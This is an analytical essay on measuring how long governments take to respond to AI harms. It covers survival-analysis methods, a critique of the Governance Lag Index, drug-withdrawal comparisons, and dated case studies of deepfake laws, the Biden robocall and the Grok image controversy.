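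A response lag does not show whether a government later withdrew the protection. Yu and Hutson note that recent US executive orders rescinded earlier AI safeguards. A dataset that records only the first response would still count the harms covered by those safeguards as addressed, so it needs a separate field for the repeal date.

### Matching laws to harms

A date is useful only if the law has something to do with the harm. There are three main ways to test the connection:

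1. lawmakers named the harm in the law's preamble or in debates;
2. the text of the law covers the harmful conduct;
3. the law came after the harm.

Timing alone doesn't show that a measure was a response to a harm, because governments adopt so many AI measures that one will follow almost any harm. For example, the flood forecasting act became law after deepfakes had appeared, but its research fellowship was clearly not a response to them.

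Checking the text is stricter, and software can help. MIT's *AI Governance Map* uses a language model to assess which risks each of about 1,000 AGORA documents covers. Among the 684 federal documents that Hung and colleagues analysed, 160 mention fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, but only 62 describe specific measures in any detail. Requiring more than a brief mention therefore excludes more than half of the apparent matches. The documents include proposals as well as enacted laws, so not all of the 62 are responses. The MIT project chose its model after comparing several models with human experts on just six documents, so the scoring also needs more checking.

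Laws that predate the AI harm cause a different problem for the text test. The EEOC sued iTutorGroup under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967. The Act's text covers the conduct, but using its enactment as the end date would give a negative lag of about half a century. For a general law, the sensible end date is the day an authority first applied it to the AI harm.

Lawmakers' own words are the best evidence of why they acted. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is a clear case because its full name includes the word "deepfakes". The motive for most laws is less clear, since a debate may mention several harms and a politician may cite a recent scandal to support a bill drafted years earlier.

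Later accounts of a law's origins are also open to hindsight bias. Le and colleagues compiled dated events that came before each of their AI policies. They checked 320 events for 50 policies and found that quotations from the sources supported 289. However, 229 of the events they kept relied on analyses published after the date of the bill, when the writers already knew which law they were explaining. No earlier events were on record for 64% of the 99 bills in their test set.

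The choice between the text and the lawmakers' words depends on what the researcher wants to know. The text is enough to establish when victims gained protection. A researcher measuring how quickly a government reacts should also have some evidence that the harm prompted the law. Reporting the lag under both tests would give a range, just as using an early and a late start date does.

Matching whole categories of harm is even less precise. Yu and Hutson compared their court opinions with the AI Incident Database and found large differences in coverage, definitions and the frequency of each harm. They concluded that federal court outcomes depend less on where AI has caused harm than on which harms existing statutes recognise. One person did all the mapping between the two sets of categories, so some of the differences may come from the mapping.

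### Responses reported in the news

Incident databases rarely label government action clearly, although many of their articles describe what happened after the harm. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that a "response" in the AI Incident Database is a public reply from an organisation or person allegedly responsible for the AI system. The paper's analysis covered 48 incidents with such a reply, but these replies don't show when a government acted.

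In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Evgenija Popchanovska and colleagues tried to classify every kind of response to AI incidents. They took 9,705 entries from the three main databases, with one news article for each, and had a language model list the actions that followed each incident. The model found none in 2,803 entries, and a formatting error lost another nine. It then gave each of the remaining 6,893 entries up to five labels from a list of 32.

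Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions made up 11.6% of the labels for AIAAIC and 15.2% for the OECD's monitor. Most entries have several labels, so the share of entries with at least one such action is higher, between 33.5% and 44.6% depending on the database. These percentages leave out entries with no reported response. Including those entries gives an overall share of roughly 24% to 32%. The team did not remove duplicates across the databases, so the same incident can appear more than once.

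Even the lower range probably overstates how often the articles report a government response, because the category includes private lawsuits. In the OECD data, 1,113 labels were for courts and law enforcement and 1,209 were for regulators and governments. The latter label covers investigations, fines and changes to the law, so researchers cannot use it to sort responses by level.

The model applied the labels fairly consistently. Two people independently labelled 300 of the entries without seeing its answers. The team measured agreement by dividing the number of labels that appeared in both of two sets by the number that appeared in either. Agreement was 0.66 between the two people, and 0.76 and 0.81 between the model and each of them. After correction for chance, it was 0.76 between the people, and 0.84 and 0.88 with the model.

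Those scores cover all 32 labels, so they are only indirect evidence about the legal ones. The people also worked from the model's list of actions, not the original articles, so they would not have noticed anything the model had left out or distorted. As a partial check, a second language model compared 375 of the extracted statements with their articles and judged 86.7% of them faithful. Most of the errors involved dropping a qualification or the name of whoever had made a claim.

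Even an accurate summary of an article does not prove that a government acted. Journalists report plans and promises as well as completed actions, and the team labelled them all the same way without checking whether anyone followed through. Some of the labelled actions also belong to a different case. One entry is about ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons. It has a label for restricting an AI system, but the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of an unrelated news summary tool.

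The labels have no dates. An article's publication date shows only that someone had reported the action by then, and a planned action may have happened later or never. The team also used only the first article linked to each entry. A regulator's fine imposed two years later would normally be missing, while an order issued within days might well appear, so lags calculated from these articles would tend to be too short.

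Researchers could still use the classification as a list of cases to look up. About 2,300 to 3,100 entries have a legal or regulatory label, and each could be checked against the regulator's case page, the court docket or the official journal to find out whether the action happened and on what day.

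## Estimating a typical lag when many harms have had no response

Even a complete list of dated government responses leaves out the harms that no government has responded to. For these censored cases, a researcher knows only how long the wait has lasted so far, and an estimate of the typical lag has to take that time into account.

Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they handle it with methods called survival analysis. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains these methods for cancer research, where researchers often measure the time from diagnosis to death or from treatment to relapse. In a study of response lags, a harm "survives" until a government responds to it.

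### Why completed cases mislead

In an invented example of ten harms, governments responded to four, after 3, 8, 20 and 30 months. The other six had received no response when observation ended, at 6, 12, 24, 24, 36 and 48 months.

The median of the four completed lags is 14 months, halfway between 8 and 20. That cannot be the median for all ten harms, because at least six of them still had no response at month 14. Completed cases skew toward short lags because slow responses often come after data collection ends, as a six-year lag would in a study that follows harms for five years.

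Assuming that governments responded to the six censored harms on the last day of observation gives a median lag of 22 months. This is still too short, because each of those waits was longer than the recorded time. Assuming that the six will never get a response makes the estimate too long, since a harm observed for only six months has had little time to get one.

### The Kaplan-Meier estimate

The Kaplan-Meier method uses each harm for as long as it was under observation. The formula, as in *Weibull Regression and Machine Learning Survival Models*, a paper on heart surgery data, is:

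S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), over every response time tᵢ up to and including t

- S(t) is the estimated probability that a harm still has no response at time t after its start date.
- tᵢ is a time at which at least one harm received a response.
- dᵢ is the number of harms that received a response at that time.
- nᵢ is the number of harms "at risk" just before that time, meaning that they had no response yet and were still under observation.
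- ∏ means that the terms are multiplied together.

Each term is the share of waiting harms that got past one response time without a response. For the ten invented harms:

| Month (tᵢ) | At risk (nᵢ) | Responses (dᵢ) | 1 − dᵢ/nᵢ | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.788 |
| 20 | 6 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.656 |
| 30 | 3 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.438 |

The harm censored at 6 months is among the ten at risk in month 3 but is no longer in the at-risk count by month 8, and it never counts as a response. The median is the first time at which S(t) falls to 0.5 or below. Here that is 30 months, more than twice the median of the completed cases.

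An estimate from so few harms is fragile. Only three were still at risk in month 30, so a single response lowered the curve from 66% to 44%. If the two harms censored at 24 months had been observed past month 30 without a response, the curve would have fallen only to 52.5% in month 30, and the data would have no median. A standard approximation gives the 44% a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 85%.

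Barenbrug, Godding and colleagues (2026), in *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology*, recommend publishing the number at risk alongside the curve for this reason. They also recommend reporting the estimate at a fixed time, which here is 79% of harms with no response after one year. Such an estimate is useful for AI harms because it can be reported even if fewer than half of them ever get a response, when we can say only that the median is longer than the period observed.

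### Hazard rates

The hazard is the rate at which governments respond to harms that have not yet had a response. Clark and colleagues contrast it with the survival probability, the chance that a harm has had no response so far.

A rough way to estimate the hazard is to divide the number of responses by the total time that all the harms spent waiting. The ten invented harms waited a total of 211 months and received four responses, or about 1.9% a month. The rate was about the same in the first year (two responses in 101 months of waiting) and afterwards (two in 110). If the hazard were constant, the median would be 0.693 × 211/4, or about 37 months. This differs from the Kaplan-Meier estimate of 30 months, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty from having only ten cases.

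Two sets of harms can have the same median lag but very different hazards. If the hazard is high for a few weeks and then drops, governments mostly act while a harm is in the news or not at all, and a harm that has waited three years is unlikely to get a response. If the hazard rises over time, a long wait suggests a response is getting closer. For new laws, the hazard should be close to zero at first, because even a popular bill takes time to pass.

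The average hazard can fall over time even if each harm's chance of getting a response stays the same. Some harms are easier to deal with than others, and governments tend to respond to the easier ones first, so the harms still waiting are increasingly the difficult ones. A falling hazard therefore doesn't prove that governments lose interest.

### Uneven censoring

The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that a harm censored at, say, 12 months was as likely to get a response later as one that stayed under observation. Clark and colleagues call this non-informative censoring. The assumption fails if researchers stop following harms that the press has stopped covering. Governments probably have less reason to act on these harms, so the estimated lag would be too short. Checking official records for every harm up to the same closing date avoids this bias.

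Even when all harms share a closing date, recent ones have been observed for less time than old ones. *Trial emulation and survival analysis for disease incidence registers* describes the same problem with kidney patients. Patients who joined the register later could expect to live longer, but researchers had followed them for less time. If governments have become faster at responding to AI harms, the early part of the curve will combine old and new harms, while the later part will rest only on old harms, from when responses were slower. The method would then overstate the lag for a harm that appears today, or understate it if governments have become slower.

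*Estimating a population cumulative incidence under calendar time trends* points out that researchers generally cannot test the assumption with the data they have. They can, however, draw separate curves for harms that began in different years and check whether the early parts match. They can also give extra weight to the remaining cases that most resemble the ones that dropped out, a method Barenbrug and colleagues describe. This method corrects only for recorded characteristics, and incident databases may not record the ones that matter, such as how much attention a minister was paying to the harm.

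### Several responses to one harm

Each response level needs its own curve, because a harm can have had a response at one level and still be censored at another, as Italy's ChatGPT case was while the final decision was pending.

Counting every response as a separate case would give the most weight to the harms that governments had dealt with most thoroughly. It would also break the assumption that the cases are independent. Counting every country separately would cause the same problems. An EU regulation that takes effect in all 27 member states on one day is a single decision, so counting it 27 times would overstate the evidence that governments take that long.

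Sometimes a company withdraws the product before any government acts. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, studied 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, leaving out malicious misuse and misinformation. They found signs of a recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of them, mostly after the harm and under outside pressure. The figure is rough because it depends on keywords in the reports, and it does not separate voluntary withdrawals from those a regulator ordered. Still, it suggests that withdrawals are common enough that an estimate of the typical lag should account for them.

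Treating a harm as censored on the day the product disappears assumes that a government was as likely to respond afterwards as before, which is doubtful. The Aalen-Johansen estimator, which is designed for this situation, estimates the probability that a government has responded by a given time, allowing for the possibility that the product disappeared first.

### Harms missing from the data

None of these methods can recover a harm that never entered the dataset. In the sample that Mumtaz and colleagues used, internal monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. The rest came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases. Mumtaz and colleagues think the database probably under-represents problems that companies found and fixed before anyone outside noticed. This is not a serious gap when the lag is measured from the first public report, because those problems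 have no start date.

A more serious problem arises if a harm enters the data because a government acted on it. Suppose ten employers use the same unfair hiring software and a regulator quickly fines one of them. If only the fine makes the news, the database will include that case and omit the nine that had no response. The safest approach is to choose the harms first, by a rule that doesn't depend on what governments did, and only then look for responses.

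A database may show no response even when one occurred, especially if the data come from one article per incident, as in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*. Treating such entries as harms still without a response today would assign a very long lag to every case whose response the article left out. A case should count as censored on the last day somebody checked the official records and found no response.

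### The Governance Lag Index

The Governance Lag Index is a rare attempt to put a single number on the lag across many AI problems. Wedd (2026), in *Quantifying the Governance Lag*, proposed it for Failure-First, a project that tests how AI systems, particularly those that control robots, behave under attack. The index uses four dates for each event:

1. documentation, when a peer-reviewed paper or a standard vulnerability database first describes the failure;
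2. framework, when a non-binding guideline first addresses it;
3. enactment, when a legislature passes a binding law;
4. enforcement, when a regulator becomes able to impose fines or stop deployment.

The formula adds the three gaps between them:

Index = (framework − documentation) + (enactment − framework) + (enforcement − enactment)

The framework and enactment dates each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, leaving the enforcement date minus the documentation date. The two middle dates can show how long each stage took, but changing them does not change the total.

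Failure-First applied the index to 90 events from 2013 to early 2026 and could compute a lag for nine. The median was 2,032 days, or about five years and seven months, and the mean was 1,825 days. The shortest lag, 65 days, was for a recall of Waymo's robotaxis after a near miss with a school bus. The longest, 3,008 days, ran from 2016 to 2024. It began when evidence became public of racial bias in COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending.

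The median of 2,032 days (5.6 years) covers only the nine events that reached enforcement. Failure-First states prominently that the other 81 had not, but still presents the median as the typical lag for AI. If all 90 events had begun on the same day, it would be too early to calculate a median for the whole group, because only 10% had reached enforcement. They began at different times, so some of the 81 may be recent. Without their start dates, nobody can tell how far off the median is.

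The start dates also mix research papers with accidents. The Waymo lag starts with an event on the road, but Wedd dates prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, from a September 2022 paper. By March 2026 the wait for an enforced law was 42 months. Wedd also describes EchoLeak, a January 2025 attack that could extract data from a working product without the user clicking on anything. Counted from EchoLeak, the wait was 14 months. A paper that demonstrates an attack isn't evidence that anyone has been harmed, though it may be a good reason for a government to act.

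The end dates are inconsistent too. The index defines enforcement as the date a regulator gained the power to act, but it ends the Waymo lag with a recall. The US road safety regulator had that power before the near miss, so the lag would be negative under the index's definition. For prompt injection, the index gives the "enactment" date as February 2025, when the first bans in the EU's AI Act began to apply, although the EU had adopted the Act in June 2024.

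Different versions of the dataset also give conflicting figures. In early 2026, Failure-First reported that prompt injection was the only event in the 133-entry version with a fully computable lag, at 1,421 days. Counted from September 2022, that lag ends in the summer of 2026, which was still in the future at the time of the report. The end date was presumably when part of the EU's AI Act was due to apply, and the EU later postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems. Failure-First's ten-event version lists 1,421 days as the approximate lag to a framework, but the 90-event version lists 136 days for that stage.

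By 25 March 2026 the dataset had grown to 154 events, of which 14 had a computable lag. The median had fallen to 1,310 days and the range had widened to 22 to 4,309 days, according to Failure-First (2026). The median fell because a few additions to such a small sample can move it by almost two years, not because governments had become a third faster. The same update reports active enforcement for 13% of events, or about 20, which is more than the 14 with a computable lag. A lag needs only the first and last dates, so the extra events should have one too. Perhaps they lacked a middle date, which the formula as written requires.

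The events are also not a fair sample of AI harms. Of the original 90, 69 involve robots, vehicles and other physical machines, and many are attacks that researchers demonstrated rather than actual injuries or losses. The index is therefore a poor guide to how long governments take to respond to harms from deepfakes or chatbots.

The source is a further reason for caution. Wedd's self-published working paper describes the index as a proposed metric that needs further validation. Failure-First sells security testing, safety audits and policy briefings, and the paper ends with a link to these services. The company therefore has an interest in showing that governments are slow. The paper's dates may still be right, but other people would need to check them.

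Re-estimating the lag would require the following for every event, including the 81 without enforcement:

- a start date set by one rule, with papers and real-world harms kept apart;
- the country or other jurisdiction whose response is being measured;
- the date of each response level reached, with its official source;
- the last date on which someone checked for a response;
- the date and reason if observation ended early, for instance because a company withdrew the product.

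The Kaplan-Meier method can include an event with no response, using only its start date and the date of the last check. Failure-First's ten-event version instead calls for at least 30 events with all four dates filled in, which would repeat the original mistake of leaving out events with no response. Prompt injection has gone 42 months without an enforced law, so its lag is at least that long, although Failure-First's *Every Industry Has Done This* describes the AI lag as "invisible as a number" because its end has not arrived.

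### Withdrawn medicines

Researchers have many more completed cases for medicines. For *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson searched regulators' records, medical journals and reference books for medicines that companies or regulators had withdrawn because of suspected harm. Almost all the withdrawals were between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first report of the reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, with an interquartile range (the middle half of cases) of 1 to 15 years. For medicines launched after 1960, the median was three years and the interquartile range was 0 to 8 years. Because the researchers measured lags in calendar years, a lag recorded as zero may have been several months.

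This sample, too, includes only completed cases, so six years is the typical lag among medicines that were eventually withdrawn. The Kaplan-Meier method cannot correct for this, because the data leave out medicines that had equally worrying reports but stayed on sale.

Six years is also likely to underestimate the delay for patients in any one country, because Onakpoya and colleagues measured only to the first withdrawal anywhere in the world. Of the 462 medicines, 179 were withdrawn in only one country and just 43 were withdrawn worldwide. In *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015) traced the first death attributed to the painkiller metamizole to 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974, and other countries took longer. Sweden allowed it back in 1995, then withdrew it again in 1999. Averaging the time to the first response anywhere to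 an AI harm would likewise tend to underestimate the delay in any one country.

That earlier study covered 95 medicines withdrawn because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38% left the market within a year of the first reported death, another 15% in the second year, and the remaining 47% later. Even among medicines that were eventually withdrawn, a reported death did not reliably lead to a quick withdrawal.

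The two sides of a dispute over the larger study show how easily missing cases can look like progress. Onakpoya and colleagues concluded that the time from report to withdrawal had not shortened consistently. In a reply, Rawson (2016), in *Drug safety*, grouped the same data by launch date and found that the median had fallen steeply:

| Launched | Medicines | Median years from report to withdrawal |
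|---|---|---|
| Before 1961 | 187 | 16 |
| 1961–1975 | 131 | 5 |
| 1976–1990 | 75 | 2 |
| 1991–2013 | 69 | 1 |

Part of this fall in lag arises because the list ends in 2013. A medicine launched in 2005 could be on the list only if its lag was eight years or less, while one launched in 1955 could have a lag of more than fifty. Slower cases among recent medicines had not finished yet, so they were missing. Rawson read the fall as a real improvement in drug safety, and some of it may be, since many countries set up drug monitoring after the thalidomide disaster of 1961. Anyone who groups completed AI lags by the year they began will find the same apparent improvement, even if governments respond no faster than before.

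A better design starts with every product, including those never withdrawn. Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, followed all 528 new drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009 until October 2013. Of these, 22 (4.2%) were withdrawn, mostly for safety reasons, at a median of 1,271 days after approval. That median is not the typical time to withdrawal for a new drug, because about 96% were still on the market. Lexchin also noted that follow-up ranged from about three years to 23, so some of the newer drugs might yet be withdrawn.

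Lexchin measures time from a drug's approval rather than from a harm. A study of response lag would need to cover all drugs with a serious safety problem on record. Eleven of the 22 withdrawn drugs had first received a serious warning, and their median time from warning to withdrawal was 329 days. Many more drugs received warnings and stayed on sale, which is not necessarily a failure. Rawson notes that regulators can restrict a drug instead of banning it, as Australia, Canada and the United States did with the diabetes drug rosiglitazone when Europe withdrew it. Measuring only the time to withdrawal would count those three countries as never having responded.

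### The Boeing 737 MAX and other comparisons

The usual example of a fast response comes from aviation. The first sign of a fault in the Boeing 737 MAX was a Lion Air crash in October 2018. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the model in March 2019, about four and a half months later and three days after a second crash, in Ethiopia, which prompted the grounding. The lag therefore depends on which crash it is measured from. The grounding was also an interim measure by a regulator that already had the power to act. Recertification and wider reform took another 20 months.

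Wedd compares this case with three others outside AI and concludes that AI governance is much slower. However, the lags start and end at different points. The 737 MAX lag starts from a crash, for example, while the prompt injection lag starts from a paper. Wedd gives a lag of about four months for the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, from the accident in March 1979 to a shutdown in July. The official report that the table lists as the "documentation" came out that October, so the index's own formula would give a lag of minus three months.

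Vioxx, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks, shows how much the measured delay depends on the level of response counted. Wedd measures about seven years from trial data in 2000 to an American drug safety law in 2007, by which time the drug was already off the market. Lexchin's records for Canada show 895 days between the first serious warning in April 2002 and withdrawal in September 2004. Delays after the financial crisis varied in a similar way. The Dodd-Frank Act became law 22 months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, but one of its main restrictions, the Volcker rule, took 82 months.

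Failure-First's 90-event analysis uses a different and worse set of comparisons. It compares the 5.6 years for AI with the time regulators take to approve a new aircraft type (12 to 36 months), a new reactor design (24 to 48 months) or a new class of drug (36 to 84 months). For aircraft, this period runs from when a manufacturer applies for a certificate to when the regulator grants it, usually before any passenger has flown in the plane. A regulator that took longer over its checks would look worse on this measure, even if the extra time prevented a crash.

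Wedd's four historical cases are at least responses to harm, but all are famous and all ended in government action. Prompt injection has no enforced law yet, so comparing it with them means comparing an unfinished case with finished ones. To find out whether aviation regulators are faster, a researcher would have to include the aircraft faults that those regulators knew about but did not act on.

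## Response times for deepfakes

Deepfakes have been in the news since December 2017. Since then, several governments have passed laws against them, brought those laws into force and begun to enforce them. Most of the laws concern sexual images. Governments have responded separately to political deepfakes, and the best-known of these responses followed a deepfake phone call.

### Laws against sexual deepfakes

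Every lag in this table starts on 11 December 2017, the date of Cole's article about the Gal Gadot video.

| Response | Level | End date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia: crime to share fake intimate images | Law enacted | March 2019 | 1 year 3 months |
| Virginia: the same crime | Law in force | 1 July 2019 | 1 year 7 months |
| South Korea: crime to make or distribute them | Law in force | June 2020 | 2 years 6 months |
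| UK: crime to share them | Law in force | January 2024 | 6 years 2 months |
| South Korea: crime to possess or watch them | Law passed by parliament | 26 September 2024 | 6 years 9 months |
| UK: platforms' duties on illegal content | Law in force | 17 March 2025 | 7 years 3 months |
| US: TAKE IT DOWN Act | Law enacted | 19 May 2025 | 7 years 5 months |
| UK: crime to make them | Law enacted | June 2025 | 7 years 6 months |
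| UK: the same crime | Law in force | February 2026 | 8 years 2 months |
| US: first conviction under the Act | First enforcement | 7 April 2026 | 8 years 4 months |
| US: platforms' removal duties | Law in force | 19 May 2026 | 8 years 5 months |
| UK: measures to block known images | Measures in force | 30 September 2026 | 8 years 10 months |
| EU: ban on "nudification" tools | Law in force | 2 December 2026 | 9 years |

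The table covers three countries and the European Union, all of which acted. It leaves out every government without such a law and many that have one, so its median lag would not be typical. Canada is among those left out. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026) reported in *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* that its government was still advancing Bill C-16, which would make it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent. They last updated their list on 16 January 2026, so Canada's lag to a federal criminal law was at least eight years and one month.

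Virginia acted early by adding fake images to an existing crime of sharing intimate images without consent. Texas's SB 751, the other early state law, applies only to deepfake videos meant to influence an election. It passed one year and nine months after Cole's article, but that lag does not belong in the table because the article was about pornography. California passed one law of each kind in October 2019. By 2026 almost every state had some criminal rule on deepfakes, according to *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, an analysis by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

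South Korea's September 2024 law on sexual deepfakes looks very fast or rather slow, depending on the start date. In late August 2024, Korean journalists exposed groups on the messaging app Telegram whose members were sharing sexual deepfakes of classmates, teachers and other women they knew. The National Assembly passed the law about a month later, and it took effect in mid-October. But South Korea had already made it a crime in 2020 to create such images for distribution, and the 2024 law extended the ban to people who possess or watch them. The one-month figure is the time the legislature took to close a gap in existing law after a scandal, so it is a poor measure of how long South Korea took to first deal with deepfakes.

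In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz first introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2024, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. At least six of the seven years and five months had passed before Congress had this bill to consider. Congress had considered other bills before then, including one on malicious deepfakes that Senator Ben Sasse introduced in December 2018, a year after Cole's article, but that bill failed.

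The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing the Act's platform duties on the day they took effect. It also opened a website where victims can complain about platforms that ignore a valid removal request or have no process for making one (FTC, 2026). The week before, it had sent reminders to large companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, TikTok and X. On 20 May it warned 12 companies whose tools turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The FTC said these companies appeared to have no removal process and risked civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

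A warning letter alleges a breach but does not penalise it, so those letters did not count as a first sanction against a platform. Four months later, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still explained to the public how to complain. The criminal part of the Act has a clear first enforcement date because a court recorded a guilty plea. To measure the delay for the platform duties, a researcher would need the date of the first lawsuit, settlement or penalty, not the date enforcement "began".

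Britain banned sharing sexual deepfakes before it banned creating them. Parliament approved the ban on creating them in June 2025, but ministers did not bring it into force until February 2026. In early January 2026, when people were using Grok to digitally undress women in photographs, sharing such an image of an adult was a crime in Britain, but creating one was not yet.

Ofcom's measures of autumn 2026 concern hash matching, in which software converts an abusive image into a digital fingerprint, or hash, stores the hash in a database and checks new uploads against it. This can stop copies of a known image from spreading, including slightly altered ones, but it cannot recognise a new deepfake that nobody has reported. It therefore deals with repeated sharing more than with creation.

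Ofcom consulted on the proposal in 2025 and brought its decision forward to May 2026 because, it said, women and girls urgently needed better protection. The government laid the amended code before Parliament on 1 June (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 1st June 2026*, 2026), and the measures came into force on 30 September.

Platforms have had a legal duty to protect people from illegal intimate images since 17 March 2025. The new code recommends hash matching as one way to meet that duty, but a company can use another method if it proves that the method works equally well, according to Ofcom (2026). The lag to the binding duty is seven years and three months, and the lag to a specific technical expectation is a year and a half longer.

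Ofcom opened a programme to monitor the new measures on 9 September, three weeks before they applied. On 26 October it began investigating the providers of two pornography services, which it did not name. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reports that staff had contacted 25 high-risk services by then. Several were installing the hash-matching system, while several others had blocked British visitors. Such a block may protect nobody outside Britain, and some British users will probably get round it.

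### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. On 8 February, 18 days later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The Act already restricted automated calls with an artificial or recorded voice, so the FCC did not have to wait for Congress.

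The 18-day figure starts from the call, which is the right starting point for the political use of a cloned voice. For cloned voices on the telephone in general, the count should start in March 2023, when the FTC warned the public that criminals were cloning the voices of people's relatives to ask for money. The FCC opened an inquiry into AI and unwanted calls that November, before the call was made, and its ruling came nearly 11 months after the FTC's warning.

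The ruling did not punish anyone. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning the call. The FCC proposed fining him $6 million on 23 May 2024 and imposed the fine on 26 September, 249 days after the call. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, had already agreed on 21 August to pay $1 million, so the first penalty against anyone came 213 days after the call.

Neither penalty relied on the February ruling on AI voices. Kramer was fined for making the calls appear to come from another person's number, which broke a separate law on caller identification. Lingo settled over its failure to check caller information properly. The FCC could have imposed both penalties if a human impressionist had recorded the message. A researcher can therefore use the fine to measure the delay between this incident and a sanction, but not the delay before the FCC first enforced the ruling.

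New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer on charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him in June 2025, almost 17 months after the call, so the state case has a date for charges but none for a sanction.

### Grok: the first month

The Grok case has the most complete set of dates because many governments responded to the chatbot at the same time. In late 2025, users of the social network X found that they could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) describes images of children undressed and put in sexualised positions, and cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

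The lags in the next table start on 3 January 2026, when Reuters reported a "flood of nearly nude images of real people". The images had been spreading since late December, as Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* also describes, so counting from then would add about a week to each lag.

| Act | Level | Date | Days from 3 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris prosecutors confirm an investigation | Formal inquiry | 2 January | −1 |
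| India's technology ministry demands a report on compliance from X | Formal notice | 3 January | 0 |
| European Commission orders X to keep documents about Grok | Preservation order | 8 January | 5 |
| Indonesia blocks Grok | Interim measure | 10 January | 7 |
| Malaysia restricts access to Grok | Interim measure | 11 January | 8 |
| Ofcom investigates X | Formal inquiry | 12 January | 9 |
| Canada's privacy commissioner extends an investigation to xAI | Formal inquiry | 15 January | 12 |
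| European Commission investigates X over Grok | Formal inquiry | 26 January | 23 |
| EU ban on nudification tools applies | Law in force | 2 December | 333 |
| Ofcom's final decision | Sanction or order | None by 14 October | More than 284 |
| European Commission's final decision | Sanction or order | None by 3 December | More than 334 |

The French lag is negative because prosecutors were responding to complaints from members of parliament, who had noticed the images before Reuters published its report. Dating the start from that report is a small error that would matter little in a lag of years, but over a period this short it reverses the order of events.

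Some of the early acts are hard to assign to a response level. The European Commission's order of 8 January was binding, but it extended an earlier instruction to preserve evidence, and a spokesperson told journalists that it did not mean a new formal investigation. Under Liu's rule, the order would probably not end the lag, because it neither changed how X treated users nor opened a review. India's notice is a stronger candidate for ending the lag, since it accused X of failing in its legal duties and demanded that the company explain what it was doing to comply. Hendrix and Jahangir note that the government was still dissatisfied with X's answer five days later.

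Official statements came first. On 5 January a Commission spokesperson called the images illegal and "appalling", but the statement created no legal duty. In Ireland, the media regulator said it was working through the Commission, while the communications minister said users, not X, were responsible. By mid-January no federal regulator in the United States had officially responded, although California's attorney general had begun an inquiry. Anyone compiling a dataset with one row per country would have to decide whether to count California's action as an American response.

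Indonesia and Malaysia were the first governments to cut off access, and the Philippines followed in mid-January. Malaysia's communications regulator called its restriction "preventive and proportionate" and said it would last until X had effective safeguards. Two days later, the regulator announced legal action against X and xAI. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access later in January, and Indonesia followed conditionally at the start of February, so each block lasted no more than about three weeks. Lifting a block does not change the measured lag to an interim measure, but a researcher should also record how long the measure lasted.

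X first limited image tools to paying users, then announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The announcement came 11 days after the Reuters report and well before any regulator had reached a finding, but after two countries had blocked the chatbot and Ofcom had opened a case. Official pressure, bad publicity and politicians' complaints may all have contributed, and the dates alone cannot separate their effects. Ofcom called the change a "welcome development" and continued its investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

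### Grok: the investigations

Ofcom opened a formal investigation into Grok AI deepfakes on X a week after first contacting the company. It contacted X on 5 January, set a deadline of 9 January for an explanation, and opened the investigation on 12 January. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, had asked for an update within "days, not weeks" and received one in that time. On the day the investigation opened, Kendall said the public would not accept any delay in finishing it, according to City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X*.

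The case was still open nine months later. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the official case page, was last updated on 14 October. By then Ofcom had gathered what it called an extensive amount of information but had not issued a provisional notice of contravention, the next formal step if the evidence supports one. X would then have a chance to reply before Ofcom reached a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year.

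The investigation also narrowed. When Ofcom opened the case, it was still considering whether Grok's maker, xAI, had its own duties under Britain's Online Safety Act. xAI had replied to Ofcom on 9 January, and Ofcom wanted more information. On 3 February it concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. Later that month Ofcom announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok from their own accounts and devices.

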